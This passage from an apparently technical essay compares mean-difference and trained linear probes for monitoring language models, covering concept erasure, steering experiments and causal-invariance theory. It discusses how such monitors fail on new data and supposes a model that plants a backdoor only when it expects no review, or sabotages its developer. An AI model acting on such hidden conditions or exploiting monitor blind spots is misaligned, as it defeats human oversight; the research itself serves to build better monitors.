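$$L \approx \log(1+e^{-b}) + \log(1+e^{b}) - w\cdot\left[\frac{\mu_+}{1+e^{b}} - \frac{\mu_-}{1+e^{-b}}\right].$$

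The first two terms are smallest at $b = 0$, and with $w$ so small the last term barely shifts that minimum. Setting $b = 0$ and including the penalty on the weights gives

$$2\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w\cdot\Delta\mu + \tfrac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = \Delta\mu/(2c)$.

The individual examples have dropped out, leaving only the two class means. The L2 penalty depends only on the length of $w$, and among all vectors of a given length, the one along $\Delta\mu$ lowers the loss most. Roger notes that the result also holds for classes of unequal size, where $b$ settles near the log-odds of the positive class and the bracket is again a multiple of $\Delta\mu$.

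Keeping one more term of the approximation connects this to the family. The curve $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $\log 2 - z/2 + z^2/8$ near zero, and with the squared term included the best direction becomes

$$w = (\Sigma_h + 2cI)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, ignoring their labels. It differs from $\Sigma$ only by the spread between the two class means, which lies along $\Delta\mu$. That difference alters the length of the answer and leaves its direction alone. So logistic regression with a strong penalty follows the same path as the formula, with $\lambda = 2c$. As the penalty weakens, the approximation breaks down, because the regression starts to depend mostly on the examples near the boundary.

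### What erasing the mean difference removes

Roger used this to answer a common criticism of probes, that they pick up information merely correlated with what the model uses. Critics point out that after erasing a probe's direction, a researcher can often train a second probe to find the same label. Roger attributed this to people using too little regularisation. Erasing the mean difference leaves no linear information about the label for a second probe to find.

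Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the theorem behind this in *LEACE*, a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations. They showed that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor $w\cdot h + b$ achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's output, such as the logistic loss.

One half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). Within each class, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the class's average score, $w\cdot\mu + b$. If both classes have the same $\mu$, they have the same average score, so always predicting that score does at least as well as the probe. The converse follows from the term $-\frac{1}{2}w\cdot\Delta\mu$ in Roger's expansion, because when the means differ, a small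 step along $\Delta\mu$ lowers the logistic loss below what any constant can achieve.

Ordinary erasure of a direction $w$ removes the component of $\Delta\mu$ along $w$, so it removes all of $\Delta\mu$ only when the two are parallel. In the two-coordinate example, the covariance-adjusted direction $(1, -0.8)$ was the better monitor, but after erasing it a linear probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63. Erasing the mean-difference direction $(1, 0)$ reduces the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance.

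*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds for the data used to compute the erasure but not automatically for new data, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label. The guarantee also doesn't force the AUROC of every linear score to 0.5. For example, if every harmless text scores 0, while 90% of harmful texts score 1 and the rest score −9, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

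Information can also remain within groups after erasure. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis, from numerical summaries of chest X-rays. A classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

It matters more for Roger's conclusion that the theorem concerns classifiers an outside observer could fit. It does not show that the model used what the erasure removed. Belrose and colleagues describe information about a concept in the activations as necessary for the model to use the concept, but it is not sufficient, because later layers might ignore the mean difference entirely.

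Their experiments with parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) show that a probe can easily read information from a layer even when erasing it there does little harm. They erased part of speech from one layer at a time of BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. Erasing it had only mild effects up to layer 8, and accuracy fell most at layer 11. But previous research had found that linear probes read parts of speech best at these earlier layers.

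Even when erasing a concept changes a model's behaviour, some of the change may come from damage to other information. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, which is good evidence that the model relies on this information. But an older method called SAL, which erases at right angles and doesn't adjust for correlations between the model's activations, raised the error to 3.24. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Simple erasure of a mean difference also works at right angles, so it could lead to the same kind of overestimate.

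### Filters and patterns

Erasing the better detector removes less information because the direction that best detects a signal can differ from the direction in which the signal moves the activations. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues, working on brain recordings, called the first a filter and the second a pattern.

Two microphones can illustrate the difference. One picks up a voice and the hum of a fan, and the other picks up only the hum. An engineer can isolate the voice by subtracting a share of the second recording from the first. This filter gives the second microphone a negative weight, but the pattern of the voice has a zero there because speaking doesn't affect that microphone. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, warns that a sensor with a non-zero weight may therefore carry no information about the class. *Learning how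 to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the best weight vector has to be at right angles to the distracting signal, so the distraction largely determines the vector's direction.

The two are linked by an identity. For a single score $w\cdot h$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot h)}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is how much one number in the activation tends to rise when the score rises by one, calculated as the covariance of that number with the score divided by the score's variance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the version for several scores, $A = \Sigma_X W \Sigma_S^{-1}$, and notes that for the linear discriminant this formula completely removes the influence of variables that only help to cancel noise.

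The two-coordinate example confirms this. Multiplying the covariance-adjusted weights by the within-class covariance gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36\\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which points along $(1, 0)$, the mean difference. Using $\Sigma_h$ instead changes only the length. So the covariance-adjusted probe is the filter, and the mean difference is its pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reaches the same pattern from the other side, by predicting each number in the activation from the label. With two classes, the regression coefficients are simply the differences between the class means.

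*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) puts the consequence for erasure this way: removing the filter removes the coordinate that one detector reads, while removing the pattern removes the linear information itself. The eraser in *LEACE* uses both. For a label with two values, its formula simplifies to

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu,$$

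where $w$ is the covariance-adjusted direction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. It uses the filter to measure how much of the signal is present, and then subtracts that amount along the pattern. This achieves the erasure with the smallest average change to the activations.

A pattern is still a correlation, because the mean difference includes every way in which the positive and negative examples differ on average. If the harmful texts in a training set are longer, part of $\Delta\mu$ represents length. There is some reason to expect the mean difference to steer better than the filter, since moving along it takes an activation from where one class typically lies to where the other does, but experiments are needed to test whether the model responds.

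### Measurements along the family

Sadeghi and Becker ran such an experiment in their comparison of probing and steering, using a layer a little under halfway through each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself. For truthfulness, they split the data by question, so that answers to the same question never appeared in both the estimation set and the test set.

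A steering direction can look powerful merely because it disrupts the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same small level of disruption. They measured disruption as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. They steered at six strengths and interpolated to estimate each direction's effect at the chosen level. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review and a short closing phrase, then measured the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones as the next word.

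The best probes had $\lambda$ near $\tau$. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spreads, their lead in AUROC over the mean difference would mean catching 56% to 72% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, instead of 2% to 28%. Steering worked best at a larger $\lambda$ in every case:

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering at $\tau$, relative to mean difference | Same, with matched texts |
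|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 100% | 54% |

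We can explain most of this by assuming that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along $\Delta\mu$. Directions at the probing end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, so most of the push would have no effect. With the side effect held fixed, these directions can be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to compensate. The prediction was right about the best region for steering in all six cases, but it underestimated the steering effect throughout for Gemma, and for sentiment it missed some of the gain from intermediate directions in Llama and Qwen.

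The last column of the table comes from a control experiment. In the main runs, the probe and the steering used different texts. For sentiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. This mismatch might have explained why probing and steering favoured different directions, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with matched texts. Steering still favoured a larger $\lambda$ than probing in all six cases.

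Many other results changed. For sentiment, the direction at $\tau$ had achieved 76–100% of the mean difference's steering effect, but this fell to 22–54%. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the mean difference's steering effect so much that the direction at $\tau$ had the stronger effect. The separation between reading and steering therefore looks solid, but the best direction for steering depends on the prompt.

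The separation also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, with ten layers tested per model. But these were the same three models and two concepts, and steering changed the model's preferences without necessarily changing its answer. Sadeghi and Becker also did not test their truthfulness directions on another truthfulness dataset, where the adjusted probes might lose their large advantage.

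### Why the gap varies

Other researchers have found no such advantage. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. They had 144 training texts for each concept, half of them positive. Mean-difference probes were among the best detectors. Sadeghi and Becker summarise the comparison as showing that mean-difference and trained probes detected concepts equally well but differed in steering.

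The algebra shows when to expect a tie. Let $\delta_k$ be the part of $\Delta\mu$ along the direction with variance $e_k$. The squared separations of the two probes are

$$\text{covariance-adjusted: } \sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{e_k}, \qquad \text{mean difference: } \frac{\left(\sum_k \delta_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \delta_k^2\, e_k}.$$

They are equal if all the directions that $\Delta\mu$ draws on have the same variance. The first is much larger if $\Delta\mu$ has a large component in a high-variance direction and a useful component in a low-variance one. Gemma seems to be an example in Sadeghi and Becker's study, since its mean difference has a large component that doesn't help to detect the concept or to steer.

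This advantage assumes that the developer knows the covariance. Wu and colleagues' 144 texts contain many tokens, but tokens from the same text are similar, so they are poor substitutes for independent examples. With so little data, estimation errors may cancel out what a trained probe gains from adjusting for the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker had more examples, with 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews.

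The scoring rule could also matter. Wu and colleagues took the highest token score in each text, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used the last token's score. When Sadeghi and Becker used the highest score instead, with directions computed at the last token, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. That result does not explain the tie, because Wu and colleagues fitted their directions to all tokens, but it shows that the two studies measured different tasks.

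In the *AxBench* training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses and the monitored model wrote the negative ones, so either type of probe could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a response. The test set included harder negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that used a related word in another sense. These would have lowered the score of a probe that relied on authorship.

A tie between the two probes can also mean that the test is too easy. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about 50 things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 that do. Both the mean difference and a logistic regression separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. When classes are this far apart, many directions get a perfect score. Gaussian classes 6 standard deviations apart and classes 10 apart would both have an AUROC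 that rounds to 1.000, so the score doesn't show which probe separates the classes more widely.

Galeone and colleagues also found that the mean difference can fail badly at steering. The model usually made up an answer about the invented things, and adding the mean difference made it refuse even less often. They suggest that the direction captured differences in how the prompts were built. A second detector, built by hand from words such as "Unfortunately" in the model's output vocabulary, also had an AUROC close to 1. Steering with it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. The cosine between the two detectors was only 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Their cosines with a direction that promotes refusal were −0.06 for the mean difference and 0.12 for the hand-built detector.

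Output format gave a different result. The model normally wraps JSON in special marks, and a single direction taken from its output vocabulary both detected this habit and, when added, stopped it on every query. Here too, a direction computed from the activations was almost at right angles to the one that worked. Galeone and colleagues concluded that the angle between a detector and a controlling direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered, although they had hoped it would. Their evidence comes mostly from one small model and 20 to 55 questions per condition, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a mean-difference probe can detect a behaviour perfectly without pointing in a direction that produces it.

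## Why might a causal probe hold up better on new data, and why might it not?

A direction that produces a behaviour sounds like a safer guide on unfamiliar data than one that merely accompanied it in the training set. But researchers use the word "causal" for three different properties:

- Sufficiency: steering along the direction brings the behaviour about.
- Necessity: erasing the direction stops the behaviour.
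- Causing the label: the feature is part of what makes the label true in the world, as smoking is part of what gives someone lung cancer.

Steering and erasure are experiments on the model, so they may not show whether a feature causes the label. That depends on how the label comes about, which may have nothing to do with a language model.

### How researchers test each property

To test sufficiency, a researcher adds the direction at several strengths and checks whether the behaviour becomes more common as the strength increases. Adding random directions at the same strengths shows how much of the change comes from general disruption. A probe that detects the behaviour well can still fail this test. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, steering by one to three standard deviations either way corrected no errors in any of seven models.

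In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs a given property of a word to make its predictions. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from BERT's activations, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this with new classifiers until none could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT could still predict a hidden word. To control for general damage, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the property back to the model as an extra input to see whether this restored its accuracy. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the hidden words correctly.

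| Property | Probe's accuracy | Words predicted after erasing the property | Words predicted after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84% | 33% | 55% |
| Type of named entity | 91% | 48% | 57% |
| Start of a phrase | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| Grammatical relation | 71% | 5% | 5% |

The probe for phrase starts was accurate, but erasing that information barely affected BERT's predictions. Erasing grammatical relations did severe damage, but so did erasing random directions. Grammatical relations have 41 possible labels, so each round of erasure removed many directions at once. The total was 820, compared with 240 for part of speech, which left almost nothing of the activation. Without the random control, grammatical relations would have looked like the most important property tested. In a second test, with the words visible, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation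 across six properties between a probe's accuracy and how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions.

The effect of erasing directions should also be measured on data that wasn't used to find them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted a model's medical answers by how they had gone wrong. Erasing three directions cut the classifier's accuracy from 51% to 26% on the data used to find them, but by only 0.2 percentage points on fresh data.

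To test whether a feature causes the label, researchers change the feature in the world and see whether the label changes, as in a randomised trial. When they can't run the experiment, they rely on expert knowledge or look for relationships that stay the same in many settings. This sense of "causal" only partly fits probes. If a person wrote the training text, it was harmful or harmless before the model read it, so the activations are effects of the text. Activations can help cause the label only when the model itself produces the behaviour.

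### Why a direction can pass one test and fail another

Steering may work where erasure fails because a strong push can force a behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take. In 2026 a researcher working alone posted a small study online that tried both tests on two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study took one direction from the mean difference and another from logistic regression. By its author's account steering worked in every case, and nearly every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Erasure gave mixed results:

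| Model and behaviour | Erasing the mean difference | Erasing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Fewer refusals |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral, refusal | Did not work | Did not work at three of four training checkpoints |

On Mistral, the mean difference failed to detect refusal, with an AUROC of 0.49. The mean difference in Gemma-2 and the logistic regression direction for sycophancy in Llama-3 both detected the behaviour, but erasing them left it intact. Neither way of finding a direction passed consistently, although two behaviours in a handful of models are too few to show which does better in general.

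When erasing a direction has little effect, the result is hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed, or the activation may hold several copies of it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that erasing the answer itself from the activations left performance mostly unchanged. A model can hardly do this task without the answer, so the erasure had probably removed too little. The author therefore went too far in considering erasure the only real proof that a model uses a direction.

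Erasing a belief can also change a model's behaviour when adding it does not. For example, a model might plant a backdoor only if it believes it has found an opportunity and expects no review. Erasing either belief would stop it, but adding the expectation of no review would do nothing if the model had found no opportunity.

Erasing a direction can also make the faulty behaviour worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. A linear probe could detect from the model's activations whether a name had appeared before, so the probe's direction was a possible cause of the errors. Removing that direction made the model do even worse, while removing control directions changed little. The direction therefore affected the model's behaviour without being the source of its poor performance.

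A feature can pass both the steering and erasure tests without being a cause of the label. For example, a model might refuse anything worded violently, including a question about how to kill a frozen program. The direction for violent wording would pass both tests because it drives refusal, but it would be a poor detector of harmful requests, since the wording isn't what makes a request harmful.

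A single probe may also combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe's direction, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Erasing these shared features changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were erased. Erasing features that only the probe relied on changed the answer on about 6% of statements, and erasing random features changed it on 1%.

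Sensitivity was one of the criteria for choosing the shared features, which explains some of this difference. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and erased them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's largest weights are a weak guide to what the model uses, but it is less clear how weak.

### The case for causal probes

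The argument for causal probes is that the features in the mechanism that produces a behaviour stay linked to that behaviour as long as the mechanism stays the same. A feature that correlates with the behaviour by accident need not stay linked to it when the data changes. For example, if the harmful training examples are long because one wordy person wrote them, length may stop predicting harm when someone else is writing.

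A feature that is strictly necessary for a behaviour is present in every case of it, so a monitor that reads the feature should not miss any, though it may also flag harmless cases. If the feature is instead strictly sufficient, the behaviour always occurs when it is present, so the monitor should never raise a false alarm, but it may miss cases that the model produces in another way. Real features are rarely strictly necessary or sufficient. Even so, a developer who is most afraid of missing a catastrophe has more reason to care about erasure, which tests necessity, than about steering, which tests sufficiency.

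The earlier example with two coordinates shows what can go wrong for a probe that relies on a correlate. The covariance-adjusted probe, with weights $(1, -0.8)$, did better there by using $h_2$ to cancel noise in $h_1$, the coordinate the model uses. The cancellation relied on the correlation of 0.8 between the two coordinates.

Now suppose the correlation within each class changes to $r$, and the developer keeps the same weights. The gap between the mean scores is still 1, but the variance of the adjusted score becomes

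$$1 + 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times r = 1.64 - 1.6r.$$

| Correlation in the new data | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, covariance-adjusted | False alarms of the adjusted probe at its old 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 14% |
| −0.8 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 21% |

If the correlation disappears, subtracting $0.8\,h_2$ adds noise instead of removing it, and if the correlation becomes negative, it adds even more. The mean-difference probe does not use $h_2$, so its false-alarm rate stays at 1%.

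In this example, the adjusted probe has the higher AUROC until the correlation falls to half its starting value, whatever that value is, so the more causal probe doesn't overtake it after only a moderate change in the data. The adjusted probe's threshold fails sooner than its ranking does. At a correlation of 0.4, the two probes rank texts equally well, but the adjusted probe is already raising eight times as many false alarms as the developer planned for. The developer could notice this and raise the threshold, since harmless traffic is easy to collect.

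Roger remarks that the mean difference is a strongly regularised probe, and *Causal Regularization* (2019) tentatively recommends regularising more strongly than prediction alone would justify when the aim is a causal model. It also says that its assumptions are oversimplified and that stronger regularisation would not solve the hard problems of causal inference.

### What else the mean difference contains

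The mean-difference probe was safe in that example because $h_2$ had the same average in both classes. Suppose another activation has two independent coordinates. The model uses the first, which has variance 1. The second has variance 4 and records a surface cue, such as phrasing common in the harmful examples. Both coordinates average 1 higher in the harmful class.

The mean-difference probe now has weights $(1, 1)$, so the cue counts as much as the coordinate the model uses. The covariance-adjusted probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives $(1, 0.25)$. On data like the training data, their separations are

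$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{1+4}} = 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+0.25}{\sqrt{1+0.25^2\times 4}} = 1.12.$$

If the cue reverses, so that it is now higher on average in harmless texts, the mean-difference probe's gap is $1-1=0$ and the adjusted probe's gap is $1-0.25=0.75$.

| The cue in the new data | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, covariance-adjusted | AUROC, first coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
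| As in training | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gone | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

In this example, the causal probe reads only the first coordinate. The mean-difference probe is further from it than the adjusted probe is, because the mean difference includes every feature that differs on average between the positive and negative examples, whether or not that feature is causal. How close a mean-difference probe comes to the causal one therefore depends on the training examples. A developer can bring it closer by matching the positive and negative examples for length, topic and style, but this only removes differences that someone thought to match.

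The 2026 post gives this kind of explanation for the odd result in Gemma-2. According to the post, a feature such as formality or length varied widely within each class, also differed between them, and dominated the mean difference. To check this, the post removes the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputes the mean difference. Erasing the new direction cut refusals by 17 points, whereas erasing the old one had raised them by 3. In Llama-3, the same correction made no difference for sycophancy and made the result for refusal slightly worse.

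Adjusting for covariance does not always protect against cues. It helped here because the cue was noisy. If the cue had a variance of 0.25, the adjusted weights would be $(1, 4)$ and the probe would rely mainly on the cue. Its AUROC would be 0.94 on familiar data and 0.17 if the cue reversed, compared with 0.90 and 0.50 for the mean-difference probe. Scores far below chance do occur in practice. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10.

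Which probe holds up better therefore depends on what changes. The mean difference is safer if coordinates with equal class averages stop varying together as they did in training, while the adjusted probe is safer if a noisy cue stops tracking the label. A developer who doesn't know how real attempts will differ from the training examples can't tell from the algebra which situation applies.

### When the mechanism itself changes

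A more basic objection is that the mechanism may not stay the same. Steering and erasure experiments show how a model produces a behaviour in cases a researcher can set up, and for catastrophic behaviour these are usually artificial. A model that is prompted to play a villain may not go through the same internal steps as one that sabotages its developer without being told to. A probe trained on text the model only read is even further from the real case, because its direction may be part of the mechanism for recognising a takeover attempt and have no role in planning one.

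*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) offers some support for this worry. In two model families, it found that the internal components that produce the concept a probe reads are separate from those that produce the model's output. If that is typical, a probe can track what the model recognises without tracking what it is about to do.

A direction can also have a strong effect in some cases and almost none in others that look similar. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions they had got wrong. They grouped the errors by how often the model repeated the same wrong answer in five further attempts. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors repeated at most twice, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors repeated at least four times. Testing only the first group would have greatly overstated how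 much the direction controls wrong answers in general.

In the example with two coordinates, suppose real attempts raise some third coordinate instead of $h_1$. Both probes drop to an AUROC of 0.50, even though the mean-difference probe had perfect causal fidelity on artificial cases. Now suppose real attempts do raise $h_1$, but only half as much, while its correlation with $h_2$ stays at 0.8. The mean-difference probe then has an AUROC of 0.64 and the adjusted probe 0.72. The adjusted probe stays ahead because it can still use $h_2$ to cancel noise in $h_1$.

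The mechanism may also change when the developer replaces the model. Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map fitted on neutral text to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the mean-difference direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its detection performance, though only three pairs met the criteria set in advance for a clear result. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that directions that steer a model are more stable across models than directions used for detection.

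### The theory of invariant prediction

The idea that causes make stable predictors has a precise form in statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, consider data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. Let $Y$ be the label and $X_S$ the complete set of its direct causes. If

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon),$$

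with the same function $g$ in every environment and random noise $\varepsilon$ that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of $X_S$, then the probability of each label given $X_S$ is the same everywhere too. The causes themselves may become more common or rarer, and any other variable may change without limit. A predictor based on an effect of $Y$ has no such guarantee.

The invariance depends mainly on two conditions. The set must contain all the direct causes of $Y$, because leaving one out can break the invariance. There must also be no intervention on $Y$ itself, because that would change $g$. The objection about mechanisms is that real sabotage may violate this second condition.

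The theory also guarantees that, if the conditions hold, the predictor based on the causes has the lowest maximum error across all possible interventions on the features. This covers only the worst case, so another predictor may do much better on a particular new dataset, as the adjusted probe did when the correlation had fallen to about 0.6.

In this theory, a "causal" feature is one that causes the label. The theory does not include a language model whose activations could be steered or erased, so passing steering and erasure tests is not enough for its guarantee to cover a direction. The feature the direction represents must also belong to the complete set of causes of the label.

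### A test on tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different groups or places. For every task, they used published research and expert advice to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the label, and a wider set that arguably do. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causes, obesity as an arguable cause because diabetes can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as an effect. They trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them on an unseen domain.

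The models with access to all features had the best accuracy on the new domain in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. Their accuracy also fell no further between the old domain and the new one than that of models restricted to causes of the label. In seven tasks, models restricted to the clear causes did little more than predict the more common label. Five tasks included features that were effects of the label. Models trained only on these effects were nearly useless and sometimes did very badly on the new domain, but adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy there in all five tasks. Methods designed to learn invariant relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguable causes.

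Nastl and Hardt concluded that the theory's assumptions seldom hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. Causal relationships vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Nastl and Hardt also suggested why using every feature might work. If domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of each label in every domain, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them.

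Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the benchmarks had not really tested the theory. In the three datasets where causal features underperformed by the widest margin, many of the features classified as causal, including place of birth and race in the income data, had the least stable relationship to the label. Many features not classified as causal hardly shifted. A true and complete set of causes wouldn't behave like this, so either the classification was wrong or hidden variables were interfering.

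Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the non-causal features either kept their relationship to the label or reversed it. The model with all features performed better when the relationship held, and the model with only causal features performed better when it reversed. The simulation's design nearly guarantees this result. The point about the labels is stronger, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to use causal features, because experts with access to the research literature apparently could not identify a stable set. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the thousands of coordinates in an activation.

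The tabular results apply only partly to probes. The new domains were other regions, groups or institutions, and those shifts may be mild compared with the shift from scripted examples of sabotage to a real attempt. In theory, predictors based on causes should do better when the shift is large. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear regression, where a large shift produces large differences in error between the candidate predictors.

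Kostin and colleagues also consider a developer who has several candidate predictors, knows that at least one suits the new domain, and has $n$ labelled examples from that domain. They prove that no method can reliably pick the better of two candidates if their errors differ by less than roughly $1/n$. Their own method can do so when the difference is larger than roughly $1/n$, given enough training data from the old domain. A developer who has seen no real attempt at sabotage has $n = 0$, and must choose between a mean-difference probe and a trained one without any such examples.

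## Do mean-difference probes generalise better in experiments?

In the algebra, which probe generalises better depends on how the test data differ from the training data, so we need experiments to find out which differences are typical. A suitable experiment fits a mean-difference probe and a trained probe to the same examples, tests both on a different kind of example, and measures how strongly each probe's direction influences the model. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2023, mostly on true and false statements. The mean-difference probe did clearly better in the first reports, but most of its advantage disappeared as researchers added models and datasets.

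The comparison in *Representation Engineering* that Zou and Roger argued over drew every scenario from one ethics dataset, so it didn't test whether probes generalise to different data. The paper does test this elsewhere. Zou and colleagues used LAT to find a truthfulness direction in LLaMA-2-Chat from a few question-and-answer pairs, such as 50 science exam questions, and then used the direction to choose answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three model sizes, the chosen answer was right 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the pairs used to find the direction. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time, and asking the model to rate each answer in words was right 47% of the time. A direction can therefore generalise to a harder dataset. But this test compared LAT only with the model's own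 answers, not with other probes, so it doesn't show which probes generalise better.

### True statements about cities and numbers

*The Geometry of Truth* tested several kinds of probe on datasets they were not trained on. Its first version, which used LLaMA-13B, claimed that mean-difference probes generalise better than other kinds and have more influence on the model's output. The claim about generalisation did not hold when Marks and Tegmark later repeated the work on LLaMA-2 models. Mean-difference probes transferred worse than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model and about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

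The probes read the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. One training set had about 1,500 statements placing a city in a country, and a second had about 2,000 stating that one number is larger than another. The test sets included Spanish–English translations, statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier collections of factual claims. They always differed from the training set in topic, and often in sentence structure. The probes sometimes transferred very well. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever method had produced the probe.

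These accuracies test a probe's direction more than its usefulness as a monitor, because Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average activation before scoring it. This removes any overall shift between datasets that would otherwise put the threshold in the wrong place. A developer could also subtract the average from new traffic, but nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so a threshold of zero would fall in the middle of the harmless scores instead of between the harmless and harmful ones.

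The first version also found that the direction from false statements to true ones varied between datasets. For statements about cities, it was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. For "larger than" statements, it pointed roughly the opposite way from the direction for "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark's preferred explanation is that the model represents truth along one direction, but the direction measured on each dataset also reflects some other feature that correlates with truth there.

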